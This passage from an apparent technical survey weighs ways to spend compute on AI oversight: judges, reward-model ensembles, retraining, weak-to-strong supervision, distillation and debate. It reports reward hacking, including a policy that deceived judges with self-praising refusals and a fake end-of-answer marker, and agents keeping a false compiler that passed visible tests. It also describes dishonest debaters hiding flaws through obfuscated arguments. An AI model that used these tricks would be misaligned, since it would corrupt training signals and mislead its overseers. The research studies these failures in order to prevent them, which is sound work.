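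The starting policy also matters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training runs from three starting conditions, in all of which the policy already produced some wrong answers that the checker accepted. Throughout the recorded period, acceptance rose and correctness fell from one starting point, while both rose from another. Having a way to exploit the checker was not enough to make training harmful, because correct answers could still become more common.

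In these experiments, making the policy more capable and optimising it harder had different effects. More search did not reliably close the gap in *SpecBench*, and in several settings the largest gaps widened as agents took more steps. The agent that wrote the false compiler had earlier produced a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the false one because its visible score was higher. In an earlier version of the study, agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 after 100.

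Adding tests of combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points for one database task but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler, which agents found hard to build even with the extra tests to guide them. For a developer with a fixed set of tests, this makes it safer to use additional compute on a larger or better policy than on a longer search with the same policy.

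## Spending the overseer's share on size, reasoning, votes or retraining

A developer can use an overseer's compute for a larger model, longer reasoning, several verdicts on each answer, several different models, or retraining as the policy changes. The counting rule gives a rough estimate of the compute each option needs. Suppose the overseer has R parameters and each answer has T tokens.

| Use of the compute | Operations per answer |
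|---|---|
| Read the answer and score it | 2RT |
| The same, with a model twice the size | 4RT |
| Write reasoning as long as the answer, then score it | 4RT |
| Score it with five reward models | 10RT |
| Write eight reasoned verdicts | 18RT |
| Retrain on one new comparison for every ten answers | 1.2RT extra |

Doubling the overseer's size takes as many operations as having the original overseer write reasoning as long as the answer it checks, but writing the reasoning takes more time.

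### A larger judge or longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues compared size with reasoning in the experiment that produced the self-praising refusals. Their gold judge graded about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce the grades. Some, with up to 14 billion parameters, gave a grade immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO to match its grades. Policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

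Enlarging the immediate judges delayed exploitation, with gold reward peaking higher and falling later, but every policy was still exploiting its judge by the end. Under the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold reward rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policy's gold reward late in training |
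|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, immediate, with a rubric from the gold judge | 0.897 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 0.851 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 0.859 | Very high |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 0.893 | Very high |

The smaller successful judge, with 4 billion parameters, agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14-billion-parameter judges did, but it may have used fewer operations. The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote 982 tokens of reasoning on average. If the smaller one wrote as much, then for texts longer than about 390 tokens it used fewer operations than a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its verdict without reasoning first.

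Judges that reasoned more briefly did worse. Versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that averaged 43 and 200 reasoning tokens had agreements of 0.799 and 0.860, and neither raised gold reward as far as the version that reasoned longer. For a 1,000-token input, increasing the reasoning from 43 to 982 tokens nearly doubles the judge's operations, but it must write 23 times as many tokens.

The high gold reward came from the self-praising refusals. One policy used the trick in all 100 answers that the researchers read. Between the refusal and the praise, it placed a marker suggesting that its answer had ended. The gold judge's instructions already warned against such tricks, and adding rules aimed at this one did not help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. As a judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, GPT-4.1 rated the 8-billion-parameter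 policy above Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons, a higher score than Gemini 2.5's.

Longer reasoning probably made the small judge a closer copy of the gold judge, including its weaknesses. This would explain why imitation mattered so much. Policies exploited judges that reasoned but had trained only with GRPO much as they exploited the immediate judges. The reasoning judges of Raychev and colleagues had also learned through GRPO without a stronger judge's reasoning to copy. They were more accurate than answer-only judges but usually trained worse policies.

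Training the judge took roughly 160 to 240 processor-hours for the imitation stage and 640 to 1,280 for GRPO, which mainly taught it to finish its verdicts in the right format. Running the judge during a full policy run took another 3,840 processor-hours, as many as the policy itself. The overseer's share of processor time was therefore about 55% to 58%, not counting the gold judge's labels.

Comparing answers in pairs takes still more compute. Eight answers need eight separate grades but form 28 pairs, and Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware. The policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge again learned to deceive judges, and did so more effectively. It scored 86% on Arena-Hard's "hard prompt" questions, compared with 39% for the policy described above, although its judge was also twice the size.

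A judge may not need to write its critique before its verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter policy turned out better in three of four settings when its judge gave the verdict first. A model writes in order, so a critique that follows the verdict cannot change it. A developer could stop such a judge after the verdict and avoid generating most of its text.

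### Many verdicts from one judge

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tested running the same judge several times on each question at DeepSeek. The judge, with 27 billion parameters, writes principles suited to the question, criticises the answers and grades each from 1 to 10. The principles vary from run to run, and each answer's final score is the sum of its grades across runs. A second model of the same size can also read the critiques and discard the half that look least sound. The table shows average scores across four benchmarks.

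| Verdicts | All grades counted | Worse half discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Much of the apparent gain comes from a weak baseline. When the judge always chose its most probable next token instead of sampling, a single verdict scored 69.9. Eight verdicts improve on that score by only 0.7 points, and 32 by 1.1. The gains flatten because averaging removes only the judge's errors that vary from one verdict to the next, not mistakes it makes every time, and eight verdicts already remove seven-eighths of the variance.

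On Reward Bench, a test of choosing the better answer, 32 verdicts from a small judge roughly matched one from a judge with 671 billion parameters. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that extra verdicts can work better than extra size. But the large judge is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so if all verdicts are equally long, writing 32 with the small judge takes about 23 times as many operations as writing one with the large judge. Eight verdicts from the small judge, with the worse half discarded, scored higher than the large judge, but writing them still takes about six times as many operations. The small judge saves memory and training compute, which matters less to a developer who already has the large model.

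Extra verdicts also did not fix the judge's weakness on questions with checkable answers. On a benchmark of such questions, its score rose from 59.8 with one verdict to 60.4 with 32, and to 63.2 when the worse half of the 32 were discarded. A reward model of the same size, which reads each answer once and writes nothing, scored 66.7. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the judge scored 69.0 with one verdict and the reward model 57.9. The type of overseer therefore mattered more than the number of verdicts. These results are all from fixed test sets, so they don't show whether a policy would take longer to exploit a judge that votes.

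### Several reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules:

- **Mean:** use the average score.
- **Minimum:** use the lowest score.
- **Variance penalty:** use the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

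Suppose five reward models all give answer A a score of 1.8. Four of them give answer B a score of 1, but the fifth has a blind spot and gives it 6. B wins 2.0 to 1.8 under the mean but loses 1.8 to 1 under the minimum. B's scores have a variance of 4, so the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 reduces its mean score from 2.0 to 0, and it loses again.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then used them to optimise a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. With reward models of 44 million parameters and best-of-n sampling from 12,500 candidates per question, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single model. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the gain was about 75%. Averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation in that case, but taking the lowest score or penalising variance among the scores did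 not. In PPO, these two methods prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered gold reward.

By the counting rule, five reward models of 44 million parameters use only 3% of the compute in a training step with this policy, excluding the value network. Five with 1.3 billion parameters use 48%, compared with 16% for one. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped at the larger size, but they compared five models with one of the same size, so the ensemble always used five times as much scoring compute. They argue that five fine-tuned copies take less compute than a larger model that must first be pretrained. That argument doesn't apply if a suitable larger model already exists, and their results don't show whether an ensemble or a single larger model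 is better at equal compute.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why averaging helps. If a proxy's average error on the starting policy's answers is small, most of the proxy reward gained in training carries over to gold reward. How much averaging reduces the error depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for this. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as reliable as the mean of

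J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models.

| Correlation of errors | 5 models | 32 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 32 | None |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.7, going from one model to five uses five times the compute and reduces the variance of the error by only 24%.

The minimum and the variance penalty don't help with shared errors either, because both rely on disagreement. If five reward models all overrate long answers by the same amount, they give exactly the scores that five accurate models would give if long answers really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot distinguish these cases. A developer needs an outside measure, such as human labels or an exact check.

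Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models from the same pretraining run share errors. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models at each size were about equally accurate on held-out data. But when one of them picked the best of several answers, models from the same pretraining run also overrated its choice, while models from other runs scored it much lower. Larger models had the same problem. Ensembles from separate pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, but pretraining five models takes five times the compute of pretraining one, and some errors remained. For example, summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and every reward model in the ensemble gave them high scores.

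Choosing models from different developers avoids the extra pretraining, but it is not enough by itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter policy whose reward was the average score from itself and three models from other families. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The four evaluators together have about 22 billion parameters, so they would use more than half of a training step's compute even if each read the answer only once.

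An ensemble needs less compute if its members share most of their computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one model with three scoring heads reached about the same gold reward as three separate models. Scoring took about a third of the compute, and training about a ninth, because the shared model needed one pass over the data instead of three. But the three heads use the same internal representation, so they probably share more errors than separate models do. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites earlier work in which ensembles whose members each had their own LoRA parameters resisted exploitation better than ensembles with separate heads.

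### Retraining on the policy's new answers

To keep an overseer accurate as the policy changes, a developer can pause the policy's training, have people or a stronger model compare some of its new answers, retrain the reward model and then resume.

The labels are often the most expensive part of retraining, because every round needs new ones. If the reward model is as large as the policy and there is one new comparison for every ten answers, training on the new comparisons adds about 10% to the compute of a training step. Retraining each round on all the comparisons so far, which worked best for Wolf and colleagues, adds an average of 25% over four rounds.

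*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that avoids most of this overhead. After each policy update, R2M trains only the reward model's scoring head and a small module that reads the policy's internal activations. It uses no new labels. In each group of answers to a question, it treats the answer the reward model scored highest as the winner and the lowest as the loser.

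One test of R2M used an 8-billion-parameter policy on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the policy's answers with a baseline's. The policy's length-adjusted win rate was 28.4% when it was trained with a frozen reward model and 34.5% with R2M. It was 30.5% when the reward model was first given extra training on labelled comparisons, and 31.0% when only the reward model's scoring head was updated. In a summarisation task, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, but both simpler methods lowered it to about 67%, so retraining can make an overseer less useful.

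R2M is risky because the new labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the policy finds a trick that the reward model overrates, the trick becomes the winning example in the next update. The gains appear to depend on information in the policy's activations, because they disappeared when Huang and colleagues replaced the activations with noise. The chat runs used only 51,200 answers, while the policies of Liu and colleagues generated more than 700,000 before their gold reward rose steeply. R2M has therefore not been tested under the amount of optimisation that produced the worst exploitation in that study.

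### What accuracy leaves out

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows how labels on the policy's own answers change a reward model. For a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, Razin, Wang and colleagues trained five reward models that differed in how many of their training comparisons used that policy's answers. A stronger reward model supplied the labels, and its scores served as the ground truth. They also made a sixth reward model by moving the ground-truth scores closer together without changing their order.

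| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Half from the policy | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| None from the policy | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Gold scores, squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

A developer who tested the five trained models only on other models' answers would choose the one that is worst at judging this policy.

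Reward variance measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for answers the policy is likely to write. Reinforcement learning works from differences in score, so a policy learns slowly if its usual answers all score about the same, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given gain. The bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. They report that their conclusions also hold with GRPO, even though it divides scores by their spread within each group.

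Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 on the policy's answers and −0.51 on other models' answers. The best predictor, at 0.94, was an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only six models, and the deliberately squeezed one strongly affects them. But even training directly on the gold reward was slower at first than training on one of the proxies.

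Accuracy became more important as training continued, because gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. The best overseer therefore depends partly on how much compute the policy gets. In a short run, a reward model that separates the policy's answers clearly may do better than a more accurate one, but its errors matter more in a long run. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that method.

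The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and the reward model that raised gold reward the most varied from policy to policy. The least accurate reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in gold reward. A developer who has spent compute on a better overseer should test it again after changing the policy. Measuring accuracy on the new policy's answers requires new labels, but measuring reward variance takes only one pass over a sample of those answers.

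## Weak supervisors training stronger students

Improving an overseer often requires a stronger model to copy or new labels from people. A developer may have neither if its policy is already the most capable model available and people judge the task poorly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied how much a strong model can still learn from a weaker supervisor. They had small language models supervise larger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than they are.

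### Measuring how much of the gap a student recovers

The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of a labelled dataset. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half, then fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling for the student.

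The performance gap recovered is

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

It is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if the student reaches the ceiling, and negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models that judged whether proposed answers were correct. On science questions, a GPT-2 supervisor was right 64.7% of the time, a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters 77.9%, and the ceiling model 93.4%. The student therefore recovered 46% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling (13.2 of 28.7 percentage points).

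Lang and colleagues also tried a better supervisor, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters that was right 83.8% of the time. The student then reached 88.1%, closing 45% of the smaller gap. The share of the gap recovered barely changed, although the student was 10 points more accurate. This share is useful for comparing training methods on the same pair of models, but a developer choosing between supervisors should look at the student's final accuracy.

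Weak supervision takes little compute. If each model trains for two passes on its own half of the data, and the halves are equally long, training the 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and using it to label the second half takes about 13% of the total compute by the counting rule. This excludes pretraining, and the ratio of the supervisor's size to the student's is also 0.13.

### Results on language tasks, chess and reward modelling

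Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested the models on 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best next move, and the human comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. In nearly every pairing, the student outperformed its supervisor.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of a larger student under the same supervisor |
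|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% at small gaps, near zero with the smallest supervisors | Recovers less |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

The reward modelling result is the most relevant to oversight, because a developer might try to build a strong overseer by training a large reward model on a small one's labels. The large model would recover only about a tenth of the gap. That share rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without using any preferences. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning.

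The language results may be too optimistic, because the models had probably seen similar questions and answers in pretraining. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by testing image models that had learned without any classification labels. AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised a student that reached 64.2%, recovering 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the ceiling of 74.9%.

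To help students overrule their supervisors, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which replaces part of each label with the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 40% chance of being correct and the student gives it 90%. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 early in training, which makes the target 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. This target barely moves the student's estimate, whereas the supervisor's label alone would have pulled it towards 0.4.

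With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly worsened results for smaller students. The method also requires a rough estimate of how often each answer is correct, so it is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

Lang and colleagues got less impressive results with the 14-billion-parameter student. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests reading comprehension that requires common sense.

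| Task | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gap recovered | Gap recovered with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 46% | 61% |
| Science questions | Qwen 1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 45% | 59% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 4% | −11% |
| BoolQ | Qwen 1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 18% | 33% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 21% | 27% |
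| CosmosQA | Qwen 1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 21% | 21% |

On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor, perhaps because the loss reinforces the student's own answers, right or wrong. Lang and colleagues instead taught the student to predict whether it would answer each question correctly. They then trained it on its own answers where it was confident and on adjusted versions of the supervisor's labels elsewhere. This recovered 15% to 65% of the gap with GPT-2 and 41% to 71% with the larger supervisor. But teaching the student to make these predictions required true labels from another dataset.

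*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also tested a training version of nested oversight, in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one. With two intermediate sizes, students, especially the largest, recovered more of the gap in chess. The method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses smaller size gaps between supervisor and student, and trains the student on full written answers. The supervisors have 3 billion parameters and the students have 7 or 8 billion, a ratio of about 0.4. The method compares a supervisor's word probabilities before and after preference training, and generates answers using words that the training made more likely. The student learns to imitate these answers, then trains with DPO to prefer them to its own.

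Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard rose by about 16.5% on average over the original models. The comparison has no student trained on true labels to set an upper bound, so this gain can't be expressed as a share of the gap recovered. Both benchmarks use language models as judges, and Liu and colleagues trained a policy that got high scores on Arena-Hard by deceiving its judge.

### When a student copies its supervisor's errors

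A pretrained student may already have most of the capabilities a task requires. The supervisor's labels then mainly need to specify the task, and imperfect labels can do that. Whether the student also learns the supervisor's mistakes depends on how easily it can predict them.

Burns and colleagues gave students labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, the student could predict the supervisor's errors and improved little on its labels. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's opinion to every question, followed by "What do you think?" This reduced the average share of the gap recovered from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

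Students also copied more errors as training went on. In reward modelling with large gaps between supervisor and student, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the share recovered, and about 15 on language tasks, but a developer needs true labels to find that moment.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn those errors. This is encouraging for oversight, but Burns and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold when people are the supervisors, because future models trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes.

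Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simple student that learns the best approximation its features allow. They divide the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, I, and a part it cannot, F. If A is the error the student would have after training on true labels, then, with all errors squared,

supervisor's error = I + F

student's error = I + A

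The student inherits part of its supervisor's error (I), filters out the rest (F) and adds error from its own limitations (A), so its error is lower than its supervisor's when F is larger than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

If the student could fit the truth perfectly, A would be zero and the student's improvement over its supervisor would equal the squared difference between their predictions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for predicted probabilities. Under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

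The student's gain over its supervisor may be fixed, or it may grow as the supervisor gets more data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* using scaling laws, in which error falls as a power of the amount of data. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data if error falls with the fourth root of the data, but only four times as much if it falls with the square root.

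In one model, the supervisor and student each fit a weighted sum of random features, with a penalty on large weights. The student can have a better scaling law than its supervisor only if the supervisor's size or penalty was poorly chosen. If the supervisor's error comes mainly from noise in its training data, a student with the right size and penalty always has a better law. If the error comes mainly from the supervisor's inability to fit the truth, the student's law is better only in some cases. The student can sometimes achieve the best possible law even when more data no longer helps the supervisor.

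This suggests caution in reading weak-to-strong results. Some of a student's gain may come from correcting faults in the supervisor that a developer could have removed by tuning it. Tuning the supervisor may also take less compute than training a large student.

### Too many weak labels

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) proved in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that adding more labels from a weak supervisor can eventually remove the student's advantage over that supervisor. In their first setting, the supervisor and student are linear models of the same size, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student still beats its supervisor when the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range.

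A student trained on too few labels learns too little about the task, while one trained on too many can reproduce the supervisor's noise as well as the useful signal. With an intermediate number of labels, the student does not have enough examples to copy the supervisor completely, and what it misses can be mostly noise. The useful range of label counts depends on the data and can split into two separate ranges.

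In the second setting, the student has more features than its supervisor. The scarcer of the two quantities, labels or student features, can limit how much of the supervisor's error passes to the student. When labels are scarce relative to features, adding too many labels removes the student's gain over its supervisor. When features are scarce, more labels help, provided the student has enough features to beat its supervisor.

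*Distillation Scaling Laws* reports a similar pattern in language models. Students were trained on the predictions of smaller models, using 8 to 512 billion tokens. Some reached a lower loss than their supervisors, but with enough tokens their loss rose back towards the supervisor's. A larger student can represent everything its supervisor does, and with enough examples it learns to copy the supervisor, including its errors.

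Labelling more data with the same supervisor is a risky default for a developer with spare compute, because it uses compute for both labelling and training and, past some point, makes the student worse. The developer can use a small set of true labels to decide when to stop.

### Choosing a supervisor for a particular student

Li and Cai's formulas also show that a less accurate supervisor can be the better choice if the student filters out most of its errors. When a developer combines several supervisors, weighting each one based on its own errors can produce a mix that is far from the best for the student. Razin and colleagues similarly found that, in reinforcement learning, the best reward model varied from policy to policy.

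Unlabelled data cannot determine how much weight to give each supervisor. Li and Cai construct two cases that have different true answers, although the two supervisors give the same labels and produce the same students in both. In one case the first supervisor should have a weight of 5/8 and the second 3/8, and in the other the weights are reversed. A developer could not tell which case applies by comparing the supervisors with each other.

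A developer can use a few true labels to find the best mix of supervisors. With m supervisors, this requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. The number of labels needed still depends on how noisy they are and how precise the answer must be. These results assume that the student's predictions are a linear function of the labels it is trained on, which is not true of a fully fine-tuned language model. Even so, a developer could train small students on labels from each candidate supervisor and compare the students on a small set of true labels.

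True labels can also improve the results from a student that has already trained on weak ones. On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. The classifier reached 72% accuracy with the original pretrained model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels. Full training on true labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even where the model's own answers were still wrong.

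### Dividing compute between a teacher and a student

Distillation also trains one model on another's outputs, but the teacher is usually the stronger model. The student learns the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* tested models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, including some students larger than their teachers, and fitted a formula for the student's loss:

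L_S = L_T + g(a/N^α + b/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on how well the student would do if it trained directly on text. The other letters are fitted constants. Teachers with the same loss are equally good, whatever their size. In Wang's experiments with judges, a judge's ability also predicted exploitation better than its size did.

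If the teacher has M parameters and trains on E tokens, the total compute is roughly

6ND + 2MD + 6ME

The terms cover training the student, running the teacher on the student's data, and training the teacher. The best division changes with the budget:

| Student's parameters | Total operations | Best use of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3 billion | Up to about 10²¹ | Mostly training the teacher |
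| Up to about 3 billion | Above about 10²⁵ | Split evenly between training the student and running the teacher, with much less for training the teacher |
| Above about 10 billion | Up to about 10²¹ | Mostly training the student |
| Above about 10 billion | Above about 10²⁵ | Equal shares for all three |

The largest budgets in the table are far beyond those of the runs used to fit the formula. The table also assumes that the teacher trains only one student, in which case the developer would do at least as well by training the student directly on text. Distillation saves compute only when the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training budget is modest.

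Some of this accounting also applies to oversight. A developer can spread the compute for training an overseer over every policy that uses it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* also finds that a teacher that must run on many tokens should be smaller and train for longer than usual, because this lowers the compute for each prediction. If the developer can store and reuse the predictions, a larger teacher with less training is better. An overseer in reinforcement learning scores new answers at every step, so it resembles the teacher that must run on many tokens.

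The shares in the table do not apply to learned overseers. Developers use such overseers mostly where they lack true answers, so they cannot train directly on the truth there, as they can with text. Loss on ordinary text is also a poor measure of how reliably a model judges answers.

The main difficulty in distillation is that a teacher can be too capable for its student. Past some point, a more capable teacher makes the student worse, because the teacher has learned patterns that the student cannot reproduce. A developer overseeing a strong policy has the opposite problem, which is that the overseer may be too weak.

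### What a fixed set of labels leaves out

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the student learned from examples that the researchers had chosen in advance. If the supervisor has a blind spot that affects one example in 1,000, it affects one label in 1,000 however long the student trains. The student may learn the error, but it cannot produce more examples that exploit the blind spot.

By contrast, reinforcement learning increases the share of answers that exploit a blind spot in the supervisor, as happened in Wang's runs. Even if a student recovers most of a gap on a fixed test, that does not show that the same supervisor could safely provide rewards.

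Weak-to-strong training could still help developers build overseers. A small model could label comparisons to train a reward model as large as the policy, and the policy could then train against that reward model. By the counting rule, this reward model uses about 17% of the compute in a training step. If it recovers only a tenth of the gap, that compute improves accuracy only slightly. Burns and colleagues did not study the reinforcement learning step, so their results don't show whether the larger reward model would be harder for a policy to exploit.

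## Debate between copies of the policy before a weaker judge

A weak overseer can also get help from a model as capable as the policy. In debate, two copies of the policy argue about an answer, and a weaker judge decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Two models, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. One model's gain is the other's loss, so both learn to point out mistakes. In most recent versions, only Alice answers, and Bob criticizes the answer.

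Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to know whether the last claim is true, not everything about both places. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim.

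Debate moves most of the oversight from the judge to a copy of the policy, which looks for flaws in an answer and reports them for the judge to check. By the counting rule, Bob uses twice as many operations to read Alice's answer and write a critique of the same length as Alice used to write the answer. Oversight therefore still takes substantial compute, but much of it goes to an overseer that improves whenever the policy does. Once training ends, the developer can drop Bob and the judge and keep only Alice's answers.

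### The theoretical case for a weak judge

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge working alone can solve only problems that are quick to solve. A judge that checks one model's answers can also handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With debate, the same judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, even if they take an enormous number of steps to solve.

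For example, two models, Alice and Bob, could debate how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. Alice states the total and how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, Alice must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits that half in two, and after about 40 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to do some subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

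In an early experiment, two programs debated which digit was in an image by revealing pixels to a simple classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited compute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only slightly more compute than solving the problem takes, even if its opponent has unlimited compute. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of the solution, Bob points to a step that looks wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the solution is.

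The published debate protocol requires an argument that a person could in principle check from start to finish, and both models must predict human judgements accurately. When people's judgements vary, the conclusion must not depend too sensitively on them. The number of judgements needed grows with K², where K measures this sensitivity. Even at K = 1, the protocol samples about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, so a constant number can still be far too many.

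*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can decide a debate by reading only log₂ s + 3 bits if a circuit of s simple logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes the output of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ s bits, then the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a billion gates, that is about 33 bits. The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited compute, and it counts only what the judge reads. Alice still has to write a billion values, so the total work remains large.

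### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of an argument that a person can check may be far too long to write out, even when the model's own reasoning is short. Debaters then have to split the problem into parts and examine only some of them, as in the prime-counting example.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found a serious weakness in debate when they had people debate physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

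Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these statements is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. He can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge can't accept that as a refutation, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument.

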